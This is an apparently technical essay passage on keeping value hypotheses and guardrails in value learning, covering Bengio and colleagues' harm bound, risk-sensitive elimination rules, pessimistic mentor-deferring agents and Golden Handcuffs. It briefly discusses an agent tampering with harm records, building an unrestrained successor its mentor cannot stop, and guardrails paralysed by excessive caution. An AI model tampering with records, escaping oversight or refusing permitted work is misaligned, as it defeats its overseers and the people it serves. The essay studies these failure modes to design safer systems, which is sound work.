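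$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1} \mid D_t] = W_t \sum_z P(z \mid h^*)\,\frac{m(z)}{P(z \mid h^*)} = W_t \sum_z m(z) \le W_t$$

The sum covers only answers possible under $h^*$, so it can't exceed 1. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value.

$W$ can still rise a long way by bad luck, but Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often that happens. If $W$ starts at 1,000, it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100,000. If the chance were higher, someone could stop the process the moment it reached 100,000, and its average value at stopping would be more than 1% of 100,000, or 1,000. But no stopping rule can raise the average of a non-negative supermartingale above its starting value. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare events, gives the full proof in a few lines. Bengio and colleagues compare $W$ to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from,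 however they time the sale.

For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the same argument gives

$$\Pr\big(P(h^* \mid D_t) \ge \delta\,P(h^*) \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. This justifies a floor rule, which eliminates a hypothesis only when its posterior drops below $\delta$ times its prior. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and $\delta = 1\%$, the floor is $0.01 \times 0.001$, or 1 in 100,000.

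How many contradictions the floor allows a hypothesis depends on how well the other hypotheses fit the answers. Suppose one hypothesis already has nearly all the probability. At an assumed error rate of 20%, each extra contradiction divides a rival's odds by four, so the rival falls below the floor once it has contradicted nine more answers than the leader. At an assumed rate of 1%, three more are enough. If every hypothesis contradicts many answers, the rule keeps those that contradict the fewest. The priors and the posteriors both add up to 1, so at least one hypothesis must have a posterior at least as high as its prior. The rule therefore can never empty the set, and the designer loses the warning that an empty set would give.

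The learner can eliminate hypotheses permanently. Deleting some hypotheses and rescaling the rest can only raise the posteriors of those that remain, so earlier deletions never push the true hypothesis below its floor. The learner can also choose each question based on earlier answers, since the proof doesn't require the answers to be independent.

No higher floor would work in every case. Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 0.1% and gives a yes a 1% chance, while its only rival gives a yes a 100% chance. If the person says yes, the probability of the true hypothesis falls to almost exactly 1 in 100,000. It stays there if the two hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the answers to every later question.

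Many cases are less extreme. If two equally likely hypotheses disagree on every question, the error rate is 20% and $\delta = 1\%$, the learner drops a hypothesis once it is four answers behind the other. The probability that the true hypothesis ever falls that far behind is $(1/4)^4$, or about 0.4%, which is below the permitted 1%.

### Checking after every answer

The words "for every $t$" matter because a learner may reconsider its hypotheses after each answer. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a true hypothesis to 5% only for a single planned check, and each further check increases that chance.

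In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) simulated surveys in which people chose between two political candidates at random, so a candidate's region had no effect. An ordinary 5% test, repeated after every 10 respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, wrongly found an effect of region in about 35% of 1,000 simulations. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that if the checks continue without limit, the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis can reach 100%. A value learner that kept using such a test to eliminate hypotheses would eventually eliminate the correct one.

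Molitor and colleagues' alternative stayed below 5%. It measures evidence against a hypothesis with a quantity that, if the hypothesis is true, averages at most 1 no matter when someone chooses to stop. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this quantity ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The prior of a hypothesis divided by its posterior is one such quantity. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, use it to estimate how many balls in an urn are green. They keep every possible count whose prior is less than $1/\delta$ times its posterior, which is the floor rule in another form. In one run with 650 green balls and 350 red ones, 61 draws were enough to establish with 95% confidence that most were green.

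The stronger guarantee requires more evidence. Molitor and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 18,021 people in 15 European countries who had chosen between hypothetical asylum seekers. At the end of the study, ordinary 95% intervals detected 24 of 27 effects, while intervals that allow for constant checking detected 20. The four effects lost were those with only marginal support, so this seems a modest loss for being able to look at the results at any time.

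Personalised AI agents already have a rule of this kind. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns a user's preferences, such as how often they want clarifying questions. The paper's test for when the agent has learned a preference limits the chance of a false finding over the whole interaction.

### The α-set

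The floor rule sets a separate cut-off for each hypothesis, whereas the α-set uses one number, $\alpha$, for all of them. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) introduced the α-set for a system that imitates a person, and Bengio and colleagues use it to predict harm.

To build the set, the learner ranks its hypotheses from the highest posterior to the lowest and calls them $h_1, h_2, h_3$ and so on. It then keeps each hypothesis whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the running total up to and including that hypothesis:

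$$I^{\alpha}_t = \Big\{ h_n : P(h_n \mid D_t) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(h_m \mid D_t) \Big\}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Running total | Posterior as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| $h_2$ | 30% | 90% | 33% |
| $h_3$ | 8% | 98% | 8.2% |
| $h_4$ | 2% | 100% | 2% |

The set contains only the leader with $\alpha = 1$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ with $\alpha = 0.1$, and all four hypotheses with $\alpha = 0.01$. It is always finite, even if the learner started with infinitely many hypotheses. A hypothesis outside the set is ignored rather than deleted, and it returns if later evidence raises its posterior enough.

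Bengio and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.4 that if $\alpha < \delta P(h^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true hypothesis is in the α-set at every time $t$. The running total never exceeds 1, so every hypothesis with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ is in the set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true hypothesis never drops below $\delta P(h^*)$, which is above $\alpha$.

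Proposition 4.5 turns this into a limit on harm. Under the same condition, and with the same probability, the following holds at every time and for every action $x$:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, h^*, D_t) \le \max_{h \in I^{\alpha}_t} P(\text{harm} \mid x, h, D_t)$$

The set contains the true hypothesis, so the highest prediction of harm in the set is at least as high as the true hypothesis's prediction. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. The majority may outvote that member, but if even the most worried member considers an action safe, it is safe. A guardrail, meaning a check that can block an action before the agent takes it, can therefore reject any action whose highest predicted harm exceeds a limit.

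Restricting the maximum to the α-set makes the bound usable. A weaker version takes the maximum over every hypothesis, multiplying each one's posterior by its predicted harm and dividing by $\delta P(h^*)$. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and $\delta = 1\%$, dividing by $\delta P(h^*)$ means multiplying by 100,000, so the bound on a probability will often be far above 1.

A small $\alpha$ also protects against a problem that more data can't solve. Suppose an outcome is bad under one hypothesis when harm occurs, and under another when somebody records harm. As long as the recording works, both hypotheses predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors. Bengio and colleagues point out that, while the recording hasn't failed, the probability that the set contains both hypotheses approaches 1 as $\alpha$ approaches zero. If tampering with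 the records counts as harmful under the correct hypothesis, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to do it.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a "bandit", a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options called arms and learns about their rewards only by trying them. Their bandit had 10 arms, each of which had or lacked each of 10 features, and a hidden list of 10 bits determined which features counted. An arm's average reward was the number of counted features it had, and individual rewards varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent knew each arm's features but not the list, so it had $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally likely hypotheses.

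The bandit exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold set at roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. High rewards were therefore dangerous, just as a company's most profitable options can also be its least safe. Each episode lasted 25 steps but ended early if the bandit exploded or the guardrail rejected every arm. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, and each guardrail rejected any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a limit $C$. The results cover 10,000 episodes.

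| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The true hypothesis's estimate | Almost no deaths when $C$ is small, many when $C = 0.1$ |
| Posterior average | The average over all hypotheses | No deaths when $C$ is small, frequent deaths and usually less reward than the cheating guardrail when $C$ is larger |
| α-set | The highest estimate in the α-set | Depends strongly on $\alpha$ |
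| Posterior times harm | The estimate of the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and harm | Very cautious, like the α-set with a small $\alpha$ |

Many agents died even under the cheating guardrail at $C = 0.1$, because the limit applies to each action separately. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of an explosion, survives about 7% of the time. The guarantee for the posterior-times-harm guardrail holds only for independent observations from a fixed distribution. This agent's observations didn't meet that condition, because its choices depended on what it had already seen.

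With $\alpha$ close to 0, the α-set guardrail kept many hypotheses and rejected almost every arm, so few agents died and few earned much reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it kept little more than the leading hypothesis and rarely rejected anything, so deaths were frequent. The extra risk raised rewards up to a point, but at $C = 0.1$ and high $\alpha$, agents died so early that their rewards fell. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the guardrail performed about as well as the simple posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.

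These results don't make a strong case for the α-set as a practical tool. If the true hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00001 for its guarantee to hold with 99% probability. When $\alpha$ is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore applies only at the cautious end of the range, where the agent may do very little.

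A further test shows why a large $\alpha$ is risky. Bengio and colleagues had the agents choose arms at random, with no rejections or deaths, to compare the estimates with the truth. For arms with a true explosion probability of 50%, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. For larger values of $\alpha$, the highest estimate in the set was still above the true probability of harm much more often overall than the theorem guarantees, because of the results on less dangerous arms.

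One likely reason is that a 50% chance of an explosion requires an unusually high average reward. When evidence is limited, the leading hypothesis will often predict something more ordinary. The hypotheses that correctly predict danger then have low posteriors, and a large $\alpha$ excludes them.

### Weighing the stakes

The α-set excludes a hypothesis for being unlikely, regardless of the consequences if it were true. In *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, Thrun, Langford and Verma use the example of the Space Shuttle to argue against this. Engine failure is extremely unlikely even when some evidence points to it, but a monitoring system that stops considering it may lose the mission.

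A particle filter represents a posterior with a limited number of samples, called particles. An unlikely possibility may get no particles, which effectively eliminates it. Thrun and colleagues instead allocate particles in proportion to posterior times risk, where risk is how much expected future loss increases if the system tracks that possibility badly.

The researchers tried this on Pearl, a robot in a home for elderly people, which had to stay out of parts of a crowded dining room where it might hurt someone. When the robot lost track of its position, a simple planner broke the boundaries 96.1 times on average with the ordinary filter and 57.4 times with the risk-sensitive one, which needed almost no extra computation. In a test on rover wheel faults, the new filter made practically no errors with 1,000 particles, while the ordinary one still made some with 100,000. That test used simulated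 data and a loss function the researchers had tuned by hand, so the Pearl result is more convincing.

The same idea gives a stakes rule for value hypotheses. Let $p$ be the posterior of a hypothesis, $L$ the average loss if it is true and the learner has eliminated it, and $c$ the cost of keeping it. Eliminating the hypothesis then has an expected cost of $pL$, so the learner should eliminate it when

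$$pL < c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose keeping a hypothesis costs a household robot's owner $1 in computation and extra questions. One hypothesis is that the owner wants books sorted by colour. Wrongly eliminating it costs an average of $20 in re-sorting, so the robot can drop it once its posterior is below 5%. Another hypothesis is that the owner cares a lot about keeping the balcony door shut, because a toddler lives in the flat. If wrongly eliminating it causes an average loss of $10 million, the robot should keep it until its posterior is below 1 in 10 million.

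If each hypothesis has a posterior probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 2 cents from dropping the first and $10,000 from dropping the second. The table shows how many more answers each hypothesis must contradict than the leading hypothesis does before the robot drops it, assuming the leading hypothesis has nearly all the probability.

| Rule | Cut-off | Extra contradictions at a 20% error rate | At a 1% error rate |
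|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes rule, book sorting | 5% | 3 | 1 |
| Floor rule, 1,000 hypotheses, $\delta = 1\%$ | 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 3 |
| Stakes rule, balcony door | 1 in 10 million | 12 | 4 |

The floor rule eliminates hypotheses too late in the books case and too soon in the balcony case. Its cut-off would be right for a loss of $100,000. If keeping a hypothesis cost nothing, the stakes rule would never eliminate one that had any chance of being true.

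The rule can go badly wrong when a designer applies it to one hypothesis at a time. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways the owner might want the books sorted. Each has a posterior of 0.1%, and dropping it has an expected loss of 2 cents, less than the $1 cost of keeping it, so the robot would drop them all before asking anything. But ten well-chosen questions at $1 each could identify the right one if the answers were true. That $10 is half of what the owner loses if the robot gets the sorting wrong. The mistake is to charge each hypothesis $1 when a single question can test hundreds of them. The designer has to estimate the cost of keeping the whole set and how much removing one hypothesis would change it.

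### Unknown priors and doubtful probabilities

The main objection to the α-set is that $\alpha$ has to be below $\delta P(h^*)$, but designers don't know which hypothesis is true and so may not know its prior. If 1,000 hypotheses have equal priors, the true one has a prior of 1/1,000, but designers often give simpler hypotheses higher priors. If each extra bit of description length halves the prior, a hypothesis that needs 40 more bits than the simplest has a prior about a trillion times smaller. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the true hypothesis's prior, and say they can offer no general guidance on estimating that prior.

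Choosing a tiny $\alpha$ to be safe may make the learner request help more often. Cohen and colleagues' learner requests help from the person when the hypotheses in its set disagree, and their bound on how often this happens grows as $1/\alpha^3$, so making $\alpha$ ten times smaller multiplies the bound by 1,000. The bound may be very pessimistic, though. In a simulation with about half a million hypotheses about how a travel agent picks restaurants, they set $\alpha$ to $10^{-14}$, and the learner requested help only about 487 times in 32,768 steps.

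A designer can also start with an initial round of questions and treat the resulting posterior as the new prior, since by then the truth will usually have a much larger share of the probability. This works well if each question divides the hypotheses about evenly, but hardly at all for a class like the one Taylor described, in which each rival differs from the truth on a single question.

The floor rule avoids the objection because it compares each hypothesis with its own prior, which the designer chose and therefore knows. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas stress that the guarantee holds for any prior that gives every possibility some weight. A bad prior only makes the set larger than it needs to be.

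The stakes rule doesn't have this protection. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the balcony hypothesis a prior of 1 in 1 billion. Its expected loss is then 1 cent, so the stakes rule eliminates it before the first question. The floor rule with $\delta = 1\%$ keeps it until its posterior falls below 1 in 100 billion.

However, comparing each hypothesis with its own prior can make the set enormous. If the learner starts with every possible program, some very complicated hypotheses will fit all the answers so far and predict disaster from whatever the agent does next. The floor rule keeps them because no answer has counted against them. A guardrail that took all of them into account would block nearly every action. The α-set excludes hypotheses with very low posteriors, but then the designer must again guess how low the true hypothesis's posterior might be. Bengio and colleagues list excessive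 caution among their open problems.

All these rules depend on a realistic model of how people answer. Suppose the balcony hypothesis and a single rival start with equal priors, and the balcony hypothesis falls four answers behind. The expected loss from dropping it is about $39,000 if the assumed error rate is 20%, but about 10 cents if the assumed rate is 1%. Under the stakes rule, the hypothesis would therefore be kept at the 20% rate and eliminated at the 1% rate, even though the answers are the same.

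The floor rule suffers less from this mistake, but it isn't immune. If the learner assumes a 1% error rate, it drops either of the two hypotheses when it is two answers behind. If people really err 20% of the time, the true hypothesis ever falls that far behind with probability 1/16, or about 6%, instead of the promised 1%. (And the guarantee disappears completely if the truth was never among the hypotheses, as *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* emphasises.)

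Even with a good model, calculating the probabilities is difficult. Bengio and colleagues assume a "Bayesian oracle" that can calculate them. In a forum post with the same title as their paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), one of them agrees that obtaining such an oracle is the hard part. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a guardrail with a margin for estimation error. The guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the estimated odds of harm by more than a deliberately low threshold. A margin helps with small errors, but it would have to be enormous to cover the difference between $39,000 and 10 cents.

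A designer can combine the strengths of the two rules by choosing a different $\delta$ for each hypothesis. The floor guarantee applies to each hypothesis separately, so if $h$ is true, the probability that the learner ever drops it is at most $\delta_h$. Setting $\delta_h = c/L_h$ therefore keeps the expected loss from a wrong elimination at or below $c$, whichever hypothesis is true and however poor the prior. For the robot with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and a 20% error rate, the book-sorting hypothesis now has to fall eight answers behind the leader instead of three, and the balcony hypothesis 17 instead of 12. Requiring five more contradictions seems reasonable, since the designer no longer has to trust the prior.

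The designer still has to estimate the loss from wrongly eliminating the hypothesis, which depends on how the robot acts on the hypotheses it has left. If the robot always asks before opening the balcony door, that mistake may do the owner very little harm.

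## Choosing actions while several objectives remain

Keeping a value hypothesis protects people only if the hypothesis can change what the system does, and the averaging in batch cutting can prevent that. A designer who eliminates hypotheses slowly therefore also has to decide how the remaining ones affect each action.

### Three decision rules

Suppose a household robot can empty its owner's attic, dust it without moving anything, or do nothing. Three hypotheses about the owner's values remain. Under H1 and H2, the owner wants the space, and under H3, the boxes there hold irreplaceable keepsakes.

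| Action | H1 (90%) | H2 (9%) | H3 (1%) | Expected value | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold: empty the attic | 10 | 8 | −100 | 8.72 | −100 | 103 |
| Modest: dust it | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.99 | 3 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The expected-value rule multiplies each of an action's payoffs by the probability of the corresponding hypothesis and selects the action with the highest total. Maximizing expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), though imprecise probabilities are one of the main challenges to it. The worst-case rule, or maximin, selects the action whose lowest payoff is highest. Minimax regret selects the action whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an action's payoff and the best payoff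 available under the same hypothesis. Under H3, the best action is dusting, with a payoff of 3, and emptying the attic has a payoff of −100, so the regret of emptying the attic is 103.

The bold action has the highest expected value, but the other two rules select the modest one. The expected-value choice would change only if H3 had a posterior above about 5%, or a loss greater than 573 instead of 100.

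The two cautious rules ignore the probabilities, so eliminating a hypothesis can matter much more under them. If the robot deletes H3, the worst payoff of the bold action, emptying the attic, rises from −100 to 8, and its largest regret falls from 103 to zero. The robot would then take the bold action under either cautious rule. A robot that maximizes expected value would empty the attic whether or not it deleted H3.

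### Paralysis

Suppose the robot keeps H3 and also considers H4, under which the owner wants nobody in the attic. Under H4, either action scores −5 and doing nothing scores 0. The two actions now have worst scores of −100 and −5, and doing nothing has a worst score of 0, so the worst-case rule picks doing nothing, however improbable H4 is. The paralysis objection is that, with a large enough set of hypotheses, almost any action will score badly under at least one of them, so the robot may never act.

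Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gave the classic objection to the worst-case rule while criticising John Rawls's theory of justice. In his example, someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but the Chicago job requires a flight the next day. Because the plane might crash, a person following the rule must take the bad job, no matter how safe the flight is. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street. Harsanyi thought the rule's basic fault was that it makes behaviour depend entirely on one contingency, however unlikely. He accepted that the rule sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where expected value gives much the same advice.

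That last claim is less convincing for a value learner, whose probabilities may be badly wrong, as in the balcony example. Harsanyi's passenger has good statistics on plane crashes, but the robot has no comparable data for H3.

Minimax regret handles H4 better. The modest action has a regret of 5 under H4 and 6 under H1, while doing nothing has a regret of 10 under H1, so the robot dusts the attic. But if either action paid −11 under H4, the robot would do nothing under this rule too. Adding an option that nobody would take can also change the choice. With the original H4, suppose the robot could also brick up the attic, which pays 15 under H4 and −1,000 under the others. Under H4, the modest action now has a regret of 20 and doing nothing has a regret of 15, so the robot does nothing.

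Value hypotheses add a problem of scale, because comparisons between behaviours don't fix a reward function's zero point or unit. Adding 200 to every payoff under H3 doesn't change how H3 ranks the actions. But with only the first three hypotheses, the bold action's worst payoff is then 8, and the worst-case rule picks it. Regret doesn't depend on the zero point, because it subtracts payoffs within one hypothesis, but it still depends on the unit. Dividing H3's payoffs by 100 makes minimax regret pick the bold action too. Expected value also needs a common unit.

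### Asking only what affects the choice

Minimax regret can also guide questions. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, consider a system that knows how its actions affect the world but not which results the person wants. The learner keeps a version space $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions. Let $f$ describe how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later times counting for less, so that the policy's value under reward $r$ is $r \cdot f$. The learner chooses the policy that achieves

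$$\min_f \; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \max_g \; (r \cdot g - r \cdot f)$$

Here $g$ is a rival policy. Regan and Boutilier describe the calculation as a game in which an adversary sees the learner's policy, then picks the reward function and the rival that give the largest gap in value between the rival and the learner's policy. If that gap is $\delta$, no policy can beat the learner's by more than $\delta$, whichever reward function in the set is true. The learner can therefore stop asking once $\delta$ is small enough, even if many reward functions remain.

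Each question is whether the reward for one action in one state is at least the midpoint of its current bounds, so either answer halves the interval. One strategy is to always ask about the widest interval. A better one is to multiply each interval's width by how often the chosen policy or its rival uses that action in that state, then ask about the interval with the highest result. In the attic, H1 and H2 both favour the bold action, so the robot doesn't need to find out which of them is right, but it does need to ask about the keepsakes.

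Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random tasks, each with 50 unknown rewards. The better strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. By then, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Asking about the widest intervals gave the learner more information about the rewards, reducing the total to 15.6%, but lowered regret more slowly.

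In a second test, the learner divided computing resources between two servers, a task with 900 combinations of state and action. Its regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. A learner that used the worst-case rule spread its questions over 68% of them and did worse, even when Regan and Boutilier scored both learners by worst-case value.

These results make a good case for checking whether a hypothesis affects the decision before trying to eliminate it. But the simulated users never gave a false answer, and Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to future work. $\delta$ guarantees nothing once the learner has ruled out the true reward. Calculating exact regret is feasible only for small tasks, though their faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

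### A pessimistic agent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) apply the worst-case rule to an agent that doesn't know how the world works. Each of its hypotheses is a world-model that predicts the observations and rewards that will follow any sequence of actions. The agent sees each reward as a number between 0 and 1, so it doesn't have to infer the reward from a person's answers.

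The agent ranks its world-models by posterior and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a chosen share $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$. If $V^\pi_\nu$ is the long-run reward that model $\nu$ predicts for policy $\pi$, the agent prefers

$$\pi^\beta_t = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu$$

As with the α-set, a hypothesis outside the set can return later. In the attic example, $\beta = 0.95$ would keep only H1 and H2, and the robot would pick the bold action. With $\beta = 0.995$, the set would also include H3, and the robot would pick the modest one. This partly answers Harsanyi's objection, because sufficiently unlikely contingencies no longer affect the choice. But the robot temporarily ignores the hypotheses outside the set, so a low $\beta$ gives little protection against an unlikely disaster.

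Cohen and Hutter's main safety result is about unprecedented events. Let $E$ be any event that has not happened yet, such as a chemical leak, and let $\mu$ be the true world-model. Now consider a second model, $\mu_E$, which is identical to $\mu$ until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. The proof has three steps:

1. Until $E$ happens, both models predict the same observations, so no evidence can change the ratio of their posteriors.
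2. The posterior of $\mu$ is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, by the same share-price argument that justifies the floor rule. The posterior of $\mu_E$ is therefore also unlikely to fall far. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the set always includes $\mu_E$.
3. Any policy that immediately causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either finds a policy with a positive worst case or hands the decision to a mentor, a trusted person or policy.

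If $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior of the second model, the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

The set of models only has to include one that can detect $E$. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or even think of it, which is useful in a safety rule because designers can't list every possible disaster.

The required $\beta$ can be very close to 1, though. Suppose $\mu$ has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and $\mu_E$ is 1,000 times less likely than $\mu$. A 99% guarantee then needs $\beta = 0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which can make the true model much more probable. But even if its probability rises nearly to 1, the agent needs $\beta = 0.99999$, because the mentor's actions can't change the relative probability of two models that predict the same observations. The result also covers good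 events, so an agent this cautious would avoid being the first to cause a cure as readily as it would avoid being the first to cause a leak.

### How a mentor keeps the agent learning

Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so an agent relying on pessimism alone might never find out that a model is wrong. Deferring to the mentor addresses this. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

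The agent thus learns from actions it would not have risked itself. Cohen and Hutter prove that, if the true world-model and the mentor's policy are among the hypotheses, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of deferring falls to zero. The results cover only long-run behavior, so they don't establish how many times the agent needs to defer. They also don't guarantee that anyone could compute its decisions in a realistic environment.

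The agent can do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads is worth 1 while tails is worth 1/2. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, which is an improvement in this case. It also means that raising $\beta$ doesn't turn the agent into a copy of the mentor, so knowing how the mentor usually behaves isn't enough to predict what the agent will do.

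### Golden Handcuffs

Golden Handcuffs, an agent design from 2026, gets similar caution from expected value. In the attic, the robot would have dusted if the loss under H3 had been greater than 573. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but Golden Handcuffs makes the possible loss large by including worlds in the agent's prior where the reward can fall to $-L$, for a large $L$ that the designer chooses.

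After a long run of good rewards, familiar behaviour looks safe and a new scheme has little to gain, since rewards can't exceed 1. But the scheme might still lead to $-L$. If the agent gives probability $p$ to receiving $-L$ forever, its expected value is at most

$$1 - (L+1)p$$

A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best expected value is −1 or lower. With $L = 1{,}999$, a probability of 1 in 1,000 is enough to trigger a takeover. Otherwise the agent follows the policy with the highest expected reward, except during occasional periods when a mentor acts so that the agent can learn.

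The first theorem is about capability. The agent's average shortfall compared with its best mentor approaches zero. Learning from mentors takes up a number of steps that grows roughly as $T^{2/3}\log T$ over $T$ steps, so it becomes a smaller and smaller share of the agent's time. The agent also has to yield for safety, but the expected number of such steps has a fixed limit:

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

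Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With $L = 1{,}999$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a prior of 1 in 1,000 on the true world, the limit is about 1.4 million steps. This is a worst-case bound, and the actual number of steps may be much lower.

The second theorem is about safety. Suppose the shortest program that can recognise an event $E$ is $K(E)$ bits long. If

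$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a fixed constant $C$, the agent's own policy never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so. The reason is much the same as for the pessimistic agent. The prior includes worlds where the reward becomes $-L$ as soon as $E$ happens, and nothing the agent sees beforehand can refute them. Simple events get the most protection. Each extra bit needed to describe an event doubles the required $L$, and this also doubles the limit on safety handovers.

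Unlike the pessimistic agent, this design has explicit rates and doesn't need a cut-off that temporarily excludes hypotheses. But nobody can compute its decisions exactly, because its prior covers every world that a program can describe. It also rules out good results that no mentor can achieve, including any that require superhuman ability. And the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

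### Learning when mistakes are permanent

Without outside help or further assumptions, no decision rule can solve the problem these agents face. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls it the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which before acting. If it tries the wrong one, it learns which action was better but can no longer get the high reward.

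Plaut and colleagues also criticise a common measure of success in earlier work on asking for help, including Cohen and Hutter's. It compares the agent with the mentor from whatever state the agent has reached. An agent that has entered Hell then counts as successful, since no policy can do better from there. Cohen and Hutter's performance result therefore doesn't protect against permanent damage, so that protection has to come entirely from their separate result on unprecedented events. Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and the mentor in the same initial state and let each follow its own path. They prove that the agent's average loss and its rate of asking for help both approach zero, even with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes.

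*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that uses no prior or posterior to decide when to ask a mentor for help. It asks when a situation is unlike those in which it has already seen the mentor act. This approach relies on local generalization, the assumption that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation increases the risk of catastrophe by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations.

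With similarity alone, an agent in the worst case either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if no mistake were permanent, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's approaches zero as the run gets longer. The agent copies actions and doesn't infer objectives, so it has no hypothesis about the true objective that it could wrongly rule out.

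A mentor isn't always available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero. Acting means following an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works in familiar situations, and its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar.

An agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. Liaw and Plaut's agent therefore abstains when a situation's unfamiliarity exceeds the natural logarithm of $T$, the number of steps. Otherwise, it groups similar situations and acts in each group until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful.

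The agent still makes mistakes inside the limit, but none is too large. Over a million steps the limit is about 14, so if the reward falls by at most 1 for each unit of unfamiliarity, one mistake costs about 14 at most. With $n$ features describing each situation, the total loss compared with the best choices is at most on the order of

$$T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1} + Tq$$

where $q$ is the probability that a situation lies beyond the limit. The average loss per step therefore approaches zero, but extremely slowly. With two features and all constants set to 1, the first term is about 83 million after a million steps, while an agent that never acted would lose at most one million. The bound becomes better than never acting only after about $10^{20}$ steps. The agent may do far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show it.

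Abstaining also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. That assumption is reasonable for a robot deciding whether to tidy an attic, but not for one with a pan of hot oil on the stove. If stopping would be disastrous under one of the candidate objectives, then abstaining is risky too.

### From uncertain worlds to uncertain values

Of these methods, only regret-based elicitation directly concerns what a person wants. The theorems for the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs concern uncertainty about the world and the rewards it will produce. Plaut's results with mentors concern which action is safe or worthwhile, and Liaw and Plaut's agent learns from rewards it observes. Applying any of these four to value hypotheses requires a further argument.

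For the pessimistic agent, the argument could start with the person's true objective $h$ and a second objective $h_E$, which agrees with $h$ about everything except $E$ and treats $E$ as a disaster. Until someone says something about $E$, no answer can distinguish $h_E$ from $h$, so a learner that keeps $h_E$ and uses the worst-case rule will avoid $E$. Isolated exceptions like this made learning from questions so slow in Taylor's example, but here they make the learner careful about anything nobody has discussed.

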